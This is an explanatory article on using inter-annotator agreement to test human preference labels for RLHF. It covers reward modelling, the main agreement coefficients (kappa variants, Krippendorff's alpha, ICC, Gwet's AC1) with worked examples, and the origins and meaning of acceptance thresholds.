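# Inter-annotator agreement as a test for accepting human feedback in AI alignment

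## Why is human feedback checked for agreement rather than correctness?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate that model. The person giving feedback, called an annotator, might pick the better of two answers to a question, score an answer out of five, or flag it as harmful. An AI model sometimes takes the same role. These judgements are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adjusting a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

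Training on bad feedback makes a model worse, so developers want to test the feedback before they use it. Many of these judgements have no answer key to check them against, so developers often check whether annotators who work independently give the same item the same label. Researchers call this inter-annotator agreement. A developer may set a minimum agreement score, called an acceptance threshold, and reject labels that fall below it.

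How well agreement stands in for correctness depends heavily on the item. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one answer only names Canberra while the other names Sydney and adds a well-written paragraph about the harbour. An annotator can check which is correct in an atlas. But if a user asks for a light joke about a religion, and one answer is a mild joke and the other a polite refusal, there is no comparable reference to consult. Two careful annotators can understand both answers perfectly and still choose differently, because they disagree about what deserves respect and what a chatbot is for.

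### From a choice to a score

Annotators can give feedback as demonstrations, numerical ratings, written critiques or comparisons (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A rating scores one response, say from 1 to 5. A safety label puts one response in a category, such as harmful or harmless. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, of which the annotator picks the better. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, says that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as a supplement (Lambert, *Lecture 8*). Even where annotators can mark an answer as slightly or much better, developers usually reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". Pairs are appealing partly because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not write themselves.

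A pile of choices cannot guide training directly, since the model will go on to produce responses that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score that predicts which responses people would choose. The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. A response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, shows, writing each strength as an exponential of a score r turns this into:

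P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of 1 point gives A about a 73% chance of being the chosen answer, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

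Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its scores fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model scores the Canberra answer 2 points above the Sydney answer. The penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator chose Canberra and about 2.13 if the annotator chose Sydney. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other, or past each other if enough such labels arrive. Training fits the annotators' choices without checking whether they are correct, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading its scores as absolute measurements.

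Suppose that many people label the joke pair and 70% prefer the refusal. For this pair alone, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 points, because the sigmoid of 0.85 is 0.70. The gap would be the same if everyone thought the refusal was better but 30% clicked the wrong button, so it can't distinguish disagreement from labeling mistakes. In many deployments, as Halpern and colleagues note, developers take the majority vote first and discard even the 70/30 split.

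Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If they optimise strongly for these scores, a small difference between the scores of two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other. Labelling mistakes that seemed minor can therefore have a much larger effect on the model's behaviour.

### Where an answer key exists

For some tasks, developers can check correctness directly. They fix the labels of some items in advance, mix these "gold items" unannounced into an annotator's ordinary work, and count how many the annotator gets right. An annotator who repeatedly prefers Sydney to Canberra as the capital of Australia is careless or misinformed, whatever the other annotators chose. The method works because something other than the annotators' judgment establishes the correct label, such as a calculation for arithmetic or a run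 of the program for code.

A developer could also fix a label for the joke pair, for instance by declaring the refusal correct. An annotator who preferred the joke would then fail the item, but this would show only that the annotator departs from the developer's view. That is useful to know if the developer wants its policy applied, but it doesn't show which answer is better. Factual material can raise the same problem. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because every statement in it is true, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Someone has to decide what the answer is for before anyone can write a gold label for it.

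Since 2025 developers have moved much of their training to tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward when its mathematical answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests, without an annotator. Programs can also label some preference pairs. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer samples one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and a program checks which response is all lowercase, so no annotator has to label the pair.

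Automatic checking leaves people with the questions that programs cannot settle, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, and the joke pair is among them. It has taken away many of the items that had an answer key, so developers can probably test a smaller share of the remaining human feedback for correctness. Agreement therefore matters more, even though its meaning is least certain for these questions.

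### Three arguments for agreement

One argument is that agreement shows a label is reproducible, meaning that other annotators would have given the same one. This matters because the standard pipeline commonly treats a single annotation per pair as sufficient. The developer then assumes that another person would have labelled the pair the same way, and can test this assumption by giving a sample of pairs to several people. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio reason that if different annotators produce consistently similar results, they have absorbed a similar understanding of the guidelines and can be expected to keep applying it. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, likewise reads high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results.

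Annotators must have worked independently for their agreement to show that other annotators would give the same labels. Two people who copy each other, or who both accept a machine's suggestion, will agree without either having reproduced the other's judgment. The sample they label must also resemble the rest of the data. Even then, the result applies only to other annotators from the same annotator pool, the group from which the dataset's annotators come. A developer can learn little from agreement among graduates in one city about what a different group would choose.

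Checking for agreement also assumes that each annotator has a settled judgement to reproduce. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption on 50 people recruited online, who chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. Their choices matched the labels already in the dataset on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the recorded labels were wrong. But it suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, which makes other annotators less likely to reproduce them.

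Another reason to check agreement is that random labeling mistakes weaken the reward model, and agreement can be used to estimate how many there are. Suppose each item has two possible labels, one of them right, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. With an error rate of 20% they agree on 68% of items, and with 30% on 58%. Under these assumptions, a developer who observes 68% agreement can infer that about a fifth of the labels are wrong without knowing the right labels.

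Experiments support the claim that such errors do harm, though moderate amounts do less than one might fear. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, let a large reward model play the part of the truth, corrupted its preferences by set amounts and trained a smaller language model on the result. While fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each further ten percentage points of error cost less than ten points in how often the trained model beat its untrained version. Above 40%, the same step cost 20 to 30 points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a gentle decline too: average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, went from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random and 0.757 with half of them random. (A random label is sometimes right by luck, so half random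 is milder than half reversed.)

Wu gives another reason to inspect labels before training rather than rely on the reward model's accuracy afterwards. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered that accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a change few developers would notice. Later training relies on the gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected responses. The average gap had halved when 16% of labels were wrong in a small model and 33% in a larger one. Even the larger model had only two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over.

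All of this depends on the errors being random, which is a strong assumption. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), randomly reversing 10% of labels lowered one training method's accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%. When the reversals depended on response length, reversing the same proportion lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, errors that depend on length teach the model something false about length.

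The evidence on close calls is less consistent. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Gao and colleagues had earlier found no significant difference between uniform errors and errors that cluster on close pairs. The two results may be compatible, because the labels on close pairs in the earlier experiment were roughly random, whereas Wu reversed every selected pair, which consistently trains the reward model in the wrong direction.

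Real annotators' errors are not spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically draw more disagreement. Yet researchers often simulate bad feedback by flipping labels at a uniform rate, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents such flips as a stand-in for labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". This is reasonable for the Canberra pair, but for the joke pair it treats the minority's opinion as an accidental mislabel.

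The remaining argument is that disagreement among people limits how well any model can score when developers try to show that it judges as people do. A flawless model compared with the labels of an annotator who errs 20% of the time will score 80%, and it could score higher only by reproducing the annotator's mistakes. Two annotators of this quality agree with each other on just 68% of items, so a model can score above the level of human agreement, although people sometimes conclude that it cannot. Low agreement still means a low limit on the model's score. On the joke pair, if opinion splits 70 to 30, a model that always makes the same choice can match at most 70% of people.

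The limit behaves this way only if the model has not learned the annotators' systematic errors. Reidsma and Carletta tested this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using artificial data whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the labels as a human annotator might, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples, and scored it on another 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than its score on the corrupted labels suggested, because some of its apparent mistakes were correct answers to mislabelled items. When they simulated an annotator who overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so at lower levels of agreement the score on them overstated the network's accuracy. Where the true pattern was faint, this could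 happen even when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was above the level that researchers in the field widely treated as a guarantee of quality.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, agreement can establish that a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, but not that it is valid, meaning that it captures what it is meant to capture. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) illustrates the difference with someone who tries to measure height by standing people on bathroom scales. Repeated weighings will make the reading more reliable, but it will never be a valid measure of height, even though tall people tend to weigh more.

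Annotators can agree with each other and all be wrong. If everyone who labels the Canberra pair prefers the graceful paragraph about the harbour, agreement is perfect but the label is wrong. Agreement alone can't determine the error rate either, because annotators who are wrong 20% of the time agree on 68% of items, and so do annotators who are wrong 80% of the time. Choosing the lower error rate means assuming that annotators are right more often than not, which no amount of agreement can establish. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses, who may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong.

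They still regard reliability as a precondition for demonstrating validity, since if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are mistaken or the labelling scheme does not fit the data. This is plainly true of the Canberra pair. For the joke pair, it depends on what the label is meant to capture. Suppose it is the share of people who prefer the refusal. If one hundred annotators split 70 to 30, and another hundred from the same pool split about the same way, then the share is a reliable measurement even though any two individuals often disagree. Discarding the pair for low agreement would throw away a sound result. If the label is meant to capture the one correct response, there may be no such response, in which case the label cannot be valid.

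The three arguments tend to leave out this difference because they are based on the premise that annotators are interchangeable. Halpern and colleagues identify the same premise in reward modelling generally, which treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth. They grant that methods built on it have worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

### What a threshold can act on

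A developer can apply an agreement threshold to an annotator, an item or a batch, and these are quite different decisions. Applying it to annotators removes people whose labels match the others too rarely, along with their past work or future assignments. This catches people who click at random, but it can also remove the one annotator who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra when the rest chose Sydney, or someone whose view of religious jokes is merely uncommon in the pool.

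When the threshold is applied to individual items, a pair on which the annotators disagree is dropped or sent to more annotators. This removes no annotators, but the dataset loses the joke pair and others like it, so the reward model has to extrapolate its scores for such requests from easier cases.

When a buyer applies the threshold to a batch, it determines whether they accept a whole delivery of labels from a supplier, so a lot of money can depend on it. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 over several batches, and the buyer throws out much of the first ones while the two sides are still settling what they want. A batch score is also the easiest to misread. If a delivery contains 950 factual pairs on which annotators agree 95% of the time and 50 pairs like the joke on which they agree half the time, overall agreement is almost 93%. The batch would pass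 most thresholds, and the score would not show that annotators were evenly split on one subject. In a separate book chapter, Artstein warns that global scores can mask such variation, and argues for using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data instead of just accepting or rejecting a labelling scheme.

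## How is agreement calculated?

The simplest measure is observed agreement (p_o), the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. If they choose the same response on 72 of 100 preference pairs, p_o is 0.72.

A raw percentage like this includes agreement that would have happened by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree on 68% of cases even though their ratings are unrelated. This can happen if both choose between two labels at random but use one of them 80% of the time, because their ratings will then match on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of items. Two conscientious annotators with a 20% error rate also agree on 68% of items, so a developer can't tell from the percentage alone whether the annotators read the responses.

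The number of labels also affects how often people agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people who guess evenly among the labels agree on half the items when there are two labels and on only a third when there are three.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that subtracts the luck. It compares observed agreement with chance agreement, p_e, which is the agreement expected if annotators labelled at random with given label frequencies:

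kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator of kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Cohen estimated p_e from the labels themselves. He supposed that each annotator keeps their own habits, such as choosing A slightly more often than B, but applies them without regard to the item. Suppose two annotators judge 100 preference pairs as follows:

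| | Annotator 2 chose A | Annotator 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chose A | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| Annotator 1 chose B | 15 | 32 | 47 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 40 + 32 = 72 of the 100 pairs, so p_o = 0.72. The first annotator chose A 53% of the time and the second 55%, so by chance both would choose A on 0.53 × 0.55 = 0.2915 of the pairs and B on 0.47 × 0.45 = 0.2115. Adding these gives p_e = 0.503, so kappa = (0.72 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.217 / 0.497, or about 0.44.

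If each pair has one right answer, the labels are balanced, and both annotators err independently at the same rate e, then kappa equals (1 − 2e)². Under these assumptions, a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to an error rate of about 17%, so about 83% of the labels are right, not 44%.

A hundred pairs is also a small sample. If p_e is treated as fixed, the standard error of kappa here is about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.26 to 0.61. Artstein and Poesio consider such an interval more useful than a test of whether kappa differs from zero, since better-than-chance agreement is a very low standard for annotators.

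Researchers have long disputed whether p_e measures chance at all. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, objects that multiplying the two annotators' frequencies gives a probability of agreement only if their labels are independent. The labels of annotators who read the same responses and follow the same guidelines are not independent, and a developer would not want them to be. One can reply that p_e is only a baseline, the agreement expected if the annotators ignored the items. But nobody observes which agreements happened by chance, so every coefficient needs some assumption about them.

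### From a percentage to kappa

With two options and balanced labels, p_e is about 0.5 and the formula reduces to:

kappa ≈ 2p_o − 1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives the same result for annotators who are equally accurate on both labels, when each label is the true one for half the items. An observed agreement of 63% becomes a kappa of 0.26, 73% becomes 0.46 and 81% becomes 0.62. Each additional percentage point of agreement raises kappa by 0.02, so scores that look close as percentages can look far apart as kappas.

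The shortcut suits preference pairs because A and B are usually positions on a screen. If the developer shuffles which response goes where, annotators should choose each position about half the time. If A is always the newer model's response, annotators may choose A much more often, and the developer has to calculate p_e in full.

Percent agreement also fails when there are more than two labels. In the handbook chapter's data, two diagnostic methods sorted 223 psychiatric patients into four categories. The methods agreed on only 58.7% of patients, but chance agreement was about 27%, so kappa was 0.43. That is almost the same kappa as for the 100 preference pairs, where the annotators agreed on 72%.

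### What ties do to the score

Many annotation forms let people mark two responses as equally good. This third option lowers chance agreement, from 50% to about 33% if annotators use all the options equally. If observed agreement stayed at 72%, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.58.

Observed agreement rarely stays the same, though, because it now depends on whether annotators call the same pairs ties. If the two annotators in the 100-pair example had been guessing on most of the 28 pairs they disagreed on, they might now both mark 20 of these as ties, leaving four disagreements in each direction. Observed agreement would then rise to 92%, chance agreement would fall to 0.363, and kappa would be 0.87.

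In a third version, only the second annotator uses the tie option, also on 20 pairs. The two had agreed on 14 of these pairs and disagreed on six, three in each direction. Observed agreement falls to 58%, chance agreement is 0.402, and kappa is 0.30. The annotators could have the same opinions of the responses in all three versions, with only the form and each person's idea of how close a tie has to be changing.

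Some developers might leave out any pair that an annotator marked as a tie. In the last example, this leaves 80 pairs with 72.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.45. These figures look like the original result, but they describe only the pairs that the second annotator found easy enough to decide. An agreement score for preference data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer counted ties.

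### Weighted kappa for graded preferences

Annotators often choose from a scale, such as "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Ordinary kappa counts any difference as a complete disagreement, whether the annotators are one step apart or at opposite ends. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for partial credit. The researcher gives each combination of labels a weight, with zero for identical labels and larger weights for worse disagreements, and calculates:

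weighted kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average weight of the disagreements observed, and D_e is the average weight expected if both annotators kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. Ordinary kappa defines chance in the same way, and the two coefficients are equal if every disagreement has a weight of 1.

The same method can handle ties by counting half a disagreement when one annotator marks a tie and another makes a choice. In the example where only one annotator marked ties, this raises the score from 0.30 to 0.36.

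Suppose two annotators use the four-point scale on 100 pairs, and each uses every label 25 times. They give identical labels to 50 pairs and labels one step apart to the other 50. Ordinary kappa is 0.33. If the weight is the number of steps between the labels, D_o is 0.5 and D_e is 1.25, so weighted kappa is 0.60. Squaring the number of steps, another common choice, gives 0.80. The choice of weights can therefore change the result a great deal, and Artstein and Poesio note that Cohen placed no general constraints on the weights.

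Evenly spaced weights can also treat a disagreement about which response is better the same as a disagreement about how much better it is. If the 50 near misses are all pairs where one annotator wrote "much better" and the other "slightly better" about the same response, the annotators agree on every pair once the developer reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected". If the near misses are instead all pairs where one wrote "A slightly better" and the other "B slightly better", they agree on only half the pairs after the same reduction, which is what chance predicts. Weighted kappa is 0.60 in both cases. A developer who plans to train only on which response won should either give extra weight to disagreements that cross the middle of the scale or calculate ordinary kappa on the winners.

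### Fleiss's kappa for several annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two people. When three or more label each item, some items produce partial agreement, and in 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss dealt with this by counting matches between annotators two at a time. If n annotators label an item and n_k of them choose label k, the agreement on that item is:

sum over all labels of n_k(n_k − 1) / n(n − 1)

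If three annotators are unanimous, all three pairs of annotators agree and the item scores 1. If they split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores 1/3. Observed agreement (p_o) is the average score across all items. With 60 unanimous items and 40 that split two to one, p_o is 0.60 + 0.40/3, or about 0.73. The same data can be reported as "60% of items were unanimous" or "annotators agreed 73% of the time", so anyone comparing agreement rates needs to check which measure each one uses.

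To calculate chance agreement, p_e, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels, squared each label's overall share and added the squares. If A and B are equally common, p_e is 0.5 and Fleiss's kappa for these 100 pairs is 0.47. Every item must have the same number of labels, but it doesn't matter who gave them, so the method suits crowdsourced feedback, where a different three people may judge each pair.

Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa generalises Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955 that also pools the annotators' labels. Pooling changes the result when annotators flag responses at different rates. Suppose a strict annotator flags 60 of 100 responses as harmful and a lenient one flags 20 of those 60. They agree that 20 responses are harmful and 40 are harmless. Cohen's method calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate, so p_e is 0.44 and kappa is 0.29. Pooling the labels uses their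 average rate of 40% for both, which raises p_e to 0.52 and gives a pi of 0.17.

The better description depends on what the developer wants to know. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when a small shared sample is used to judge the reliability of a large dataset that annotators mostly label alone. Any response in that dataset might have gone to the strict annotator or the lenient one, so the difference between them makes the labels less reproducible and should lower the score. Standard preference data, with one label per pair, fits this case. Artstein and Poesio see a use for Cohen's version in judging the labels on which two people agree, since a strict annotator's "harmful" label is more convincing when a lenient colleague agrees than when another strict one does. In practice the choice often matters little. When they compared pooled and individual frequencies in a study with 18 annotators,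 the results never differed beyond the third decimal place.

### Krippendorff's alpha for incomplete data

Human feedback often has gaps. Annotators leave, skip items or see different portions of a dataset, so some pairs have five labels and others have two. Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on methods for analysing the content of texts, developed a coefficient that can use all of these:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

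The formula looks the same as weighted kappa, but D_e comes from everyone's labels pooled together. A small example shows how it handles gaps:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | – | – | A |
| Annotator 2 | A | – | B | A | B | A |
| Annotator 3 | – | B | B | – | B | B |

We exclude pair 4 because its only label has nothing to be compared with, which leaves 12 labels. For each one, we calculate the share of the other labels on the same pair that differ from it. On pair 2, the two labels differ from each other, which contributes 1 + 1. On pair 6, each A differs from one of the other two labels and the B differs from both, which contributes 0.5 + 0.5 + 1. The remaining labels contribute 0. D_o is the average of these shares, 4/12, or 0.33.

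D_e is calculated the same way, but ignoring the pairs. Of the 12 labels, five are A and seven are B. Each A differs from seven of the other 11 labels, and each B from five. The average proportion that differ is 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.53, or about 0.37. D_e is therefore the probability that two labels drawn at random from everyone's labels differ. The second label is drawn without replacing the first, which is a small-sample correction that Fleiss's kappa lacks. With complete data and unordered categories, alpha and kappa become nearly identical as the dataset grows.

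Alpha can also handle different kinds of label by using different distances between them. For categories, any two different labels are a distance of 1 apart. For numerical ratings, the usual distance is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 5 and 2 counts nine times as much as one between 5 and 4. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances produce different values of alpha from the same labels, and that sometimes there is no obvious reason to choose one distance over another.

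Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, but it doesn't correct for any bias this causes. If annotators skip the pairs they find hardest, the remaining labels will agree more than a full set would have, and alpha will be too high.

### The intraclass correlation for numerical ratings

When annotators score responses, say from 1 to 5, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from differences between the responses, as opposed to differences between scores for the same response. In its simplest form, with k annotators per response:

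ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSB, the mean square between responses, grows when the responses' average scores are far apart. MSW, the mean square within responses, grows when annotators give the same response different scores. The ICC is zero when two scores for the same response are no more alike than scores for different responses. It uses this baseline in place of p_e, the chance agreement in kappa.

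Suppose one annotator gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same score, so ordinary kappa is −0.23. The mean square between responses (MSB) is 3.33 and the mean square within responses (MSW) is 0.5, so the ICC is 0.74. Alpha with squared distances is similar, at 0.71. The "consistency" version of the ICC, which ignores constant differences between annotators, is a perfect 1.

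Each of these figures may be right for some purpose. If the developer turns each annotator's scores into preference pairs, the one-point difference in strictness disappears because both annotators rank the responses identically. If the developer instead keeps every response that scores at least 4, the first annotator's scores would keep two responses and the second's only one, so consistency would be a misleading standard for that use.

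A reader also needs to know whether the ICC describes one annotator's scores or the average of several. For the two annotators above, it is 0.74 for one annotator's scores and 0.85 for their average, because averaging cancels some of the differences between them. The second figure applies if the developer will train on the average. The ICC treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though annotators may not. The ICC also depends on the responses in the sample. If they are all about equally good, MSB is small and the ICC will be low, even if the annotators are as careful as before.

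### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Kappa, pi and alpha are calculated as if any label could match another by chance. The statistician Gwet considers this unrealistic. On his account, annotators know the right label for some items and guess on the rest, so agreement is due to chance only when at least one of them has guessed.

Suppose two annotators each guess on 40% of a balanced set of items, picking either label with equal probability. Half of those guesses are wrong, so each annotator has a 20% error rate. Both know the answer on 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of items. On the other 64%, at least one is guessing, and they agree on half of these by luck, which is 32% of all items. Observed agreement is therefore 68%. Gwet defines the true reliability by removing the lucky agreements from the data. For every 100 items, this removes 32 and leaves 68, of which 36 are agreements, so the true reliability is 0.53.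 Kappa is only 0.36 because it deducts more for chance.

In real data nobody can see who guessed. Gwet therefore estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly annotators use the labels, reasoning that if one label really is much more common, an even split suggests a lot of guessing. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with two labels its chance agreement is:

p_e = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the pooled share of one of the labels. With q labels it is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over all labels, divided by q − 1. This p_e is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are balanced, and shrinks as one label takes over, whereas kappa's grows. With a 95 to 5 split, chance agreement is 0.905 for kappa and 0.095 for AC1, so the two can differ enormously on data such as safety labels, where harmful responses may be rare.

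Gwet tested AC1 by simulating annotators who guess on 5% of items when one label is correct 95% of the time. AC1 came within 1% of the true reliability on average, while kappa was 32% to 39% too low. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as his theory assumes, so this mainly confirms the mathematics. Real annotators who are unsure may pick the common label or the longer response instead of choosing at random, and then the balance of labels is a poor guide to how much they guessed.

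For shuffled preference pairs, the choice between AC1 and kappa makes almost no difference. When labels are balanced, AC1 and kappa both reduce to 2p_o − 1, so both give 0.36 in the guessing example above, well below the 0.53 that Gwet treats as the true value. For the 100 pairs on which annotators agreed 72% of the time, Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1 all round to 0.44.

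AC2 extends the approach to partial agreement, so it suits graded preferences and ratings in which annotators favour one end of the scale. The user again has to choose the weights, and Gwet's software package, *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (2019), offers several sets.

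## What counts as enough agreement?

To decide whether to accept a batch of labels, developers compare its kappa with a cut-off. Most of the cut-offs in use come from medicine and the social sciences, and they lead to different decisions on the same score. For example, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" agreement on the best-known scale, but under a common standard in content analysis, data with that score are too unreliable to use.

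### Where the cut-offs came from

The word "moderate" comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who named six ranges of kappa:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and defended them only as useful benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients (kappa 0.21) and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients (kappa 0.30). Both kappas count as "fair". If the four classes are merged into two, with certain and probable cases in one and the rest in the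 other, kappa for the Winnipeg patients rises to 0.41, which counts as "moderate", even though the neurologists' diagnoses are the same.

The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's field, content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories and look for relationships in the results. By convention, they rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Reidsma and Carletta trace the argument for 0.80 to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below that level. Random coding errors do weaken correlations. If the true correlation is 0.5, a researcher can expect to observe about 0.4 when both variables have a reliability of 0.8, and 0.25 when both have a reliability of 0.5.

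Carletta brought the rule to language technology in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), where she urged her colleagues to adopt content analysts' methods, including kappa. She assumed that kappa was similar enough to alpha for the rule to carry over. By 2008, she and Reidsma considered the rule irrelevant to data for training a model, because disagreement affects a model differently from how it affects a correlation.

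The usual floor of 0.40 for the intraclass correlation (ICC) has a clinical origin. Fleiss rated kappas below 0.40 as poor in his 1981 textbook, and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti later used the same floor for the ICC in guidelines on psychological tests. These were rules of thumb about how useful a measurement would be to a clinician. Gwet observes in a handbook from AgreeStat that disciplines have generally decided what counts as a good kappa from their own accumulated experience.

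Data companies recommend these cut-offs to AI developers, although none was derived from the effect of labels on a trained model. In *Krippendorff's alpha*, Appen advises customers to require 0.800 for training data and 0.667 for exploratory work, and to set the minimum before labelling starts so that nobody can rationalise the result afterwards. That advice only works if the developer also chooses the version of the coefficient in advance. In Appen's example, three annotators rate responses as not toxic, somewhat toxic or highly toxic. Their alpha is 0.52 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.73 if the calculation treats the labels as ordered, so the choice of calculation determines whether the same ratings are unusable or tentatively acceptable.

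In *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, Label Studio recommends a lower threshold of about 0.6 for preference data. It warns that labels with agreement below this level reflect individual variation and that a model trained on them will learn noise. It also concedes that annotators can reach high agreement by all favouring length or a confident tone.

A developer can also reach a cut-off by raising the agreement score without improving the labels. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists several ways this happens, such as recruiting annotators who know each other well, training them without documenting the training, or letting them settle uncertain cases by consensus. In these cases, another team could not reproduce the labels from the written instructions alone, even though the score suggests it could.

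### How accurate are annotators who agree?

One way to give a cut-off some meaning is to ask how many wrong labels it allows. Suppose each pair has one right answer and two annotators, both with accuracy a, err independently. Their agreement is a² + (1 − a)², and solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2p_o − 1)) / 2

For an observed agreement (p_o) of 72%, accuracy is about 83%, unless the annotators make the same mistakes for the same reasons. With balanced labels, the cut-offs translate as follows:

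| Kappa | Observed agreement | Accuracy of each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.667 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 95% |

A developer who insists on a kappa of 0.80 therefore allows at most about 5% wrong labels. The experiments on random errors suggest that this is stricter than training requires. Gao and colleagues found only a gradual decline at error rates below 30%, a rate that corresponds to a kappa of 0.16, or "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. In Wu's reward models, the score gap halved at error rates corresponding to a kappa of 0.46 for the small model and 0.12 for the larger one. Neither experiment supports a universal cut-off, but both make it hard to claim that a model learns only noise from labels with a kappa below 0.6.

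Labels for evaluation may need a stricter standard than labels for training. Random label errors can average out over a large training set, but they distort test scores however large the test set is. If 17% of binary test labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models' accuracy will appear as about 6.6 points on average.

The 83% figure also assumes that both annotators are equally accurate. If one is right 95% of the time and the other only 74%, they will still agree on about 72% of pairs. A third annotator can reveal the difference. Suppose annotator 1 agrees with each of the others on 72% of pairs, but the others agree with each other on only 62%. If errors are independent and labels are balanced, the kappa between two annotators is the product of their values of 2a − 1, where a is an annotator's accuracy. Solving the equations for the three pairs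 gives an accuracy of 95% for annotator 1 and about 74% for the other two.

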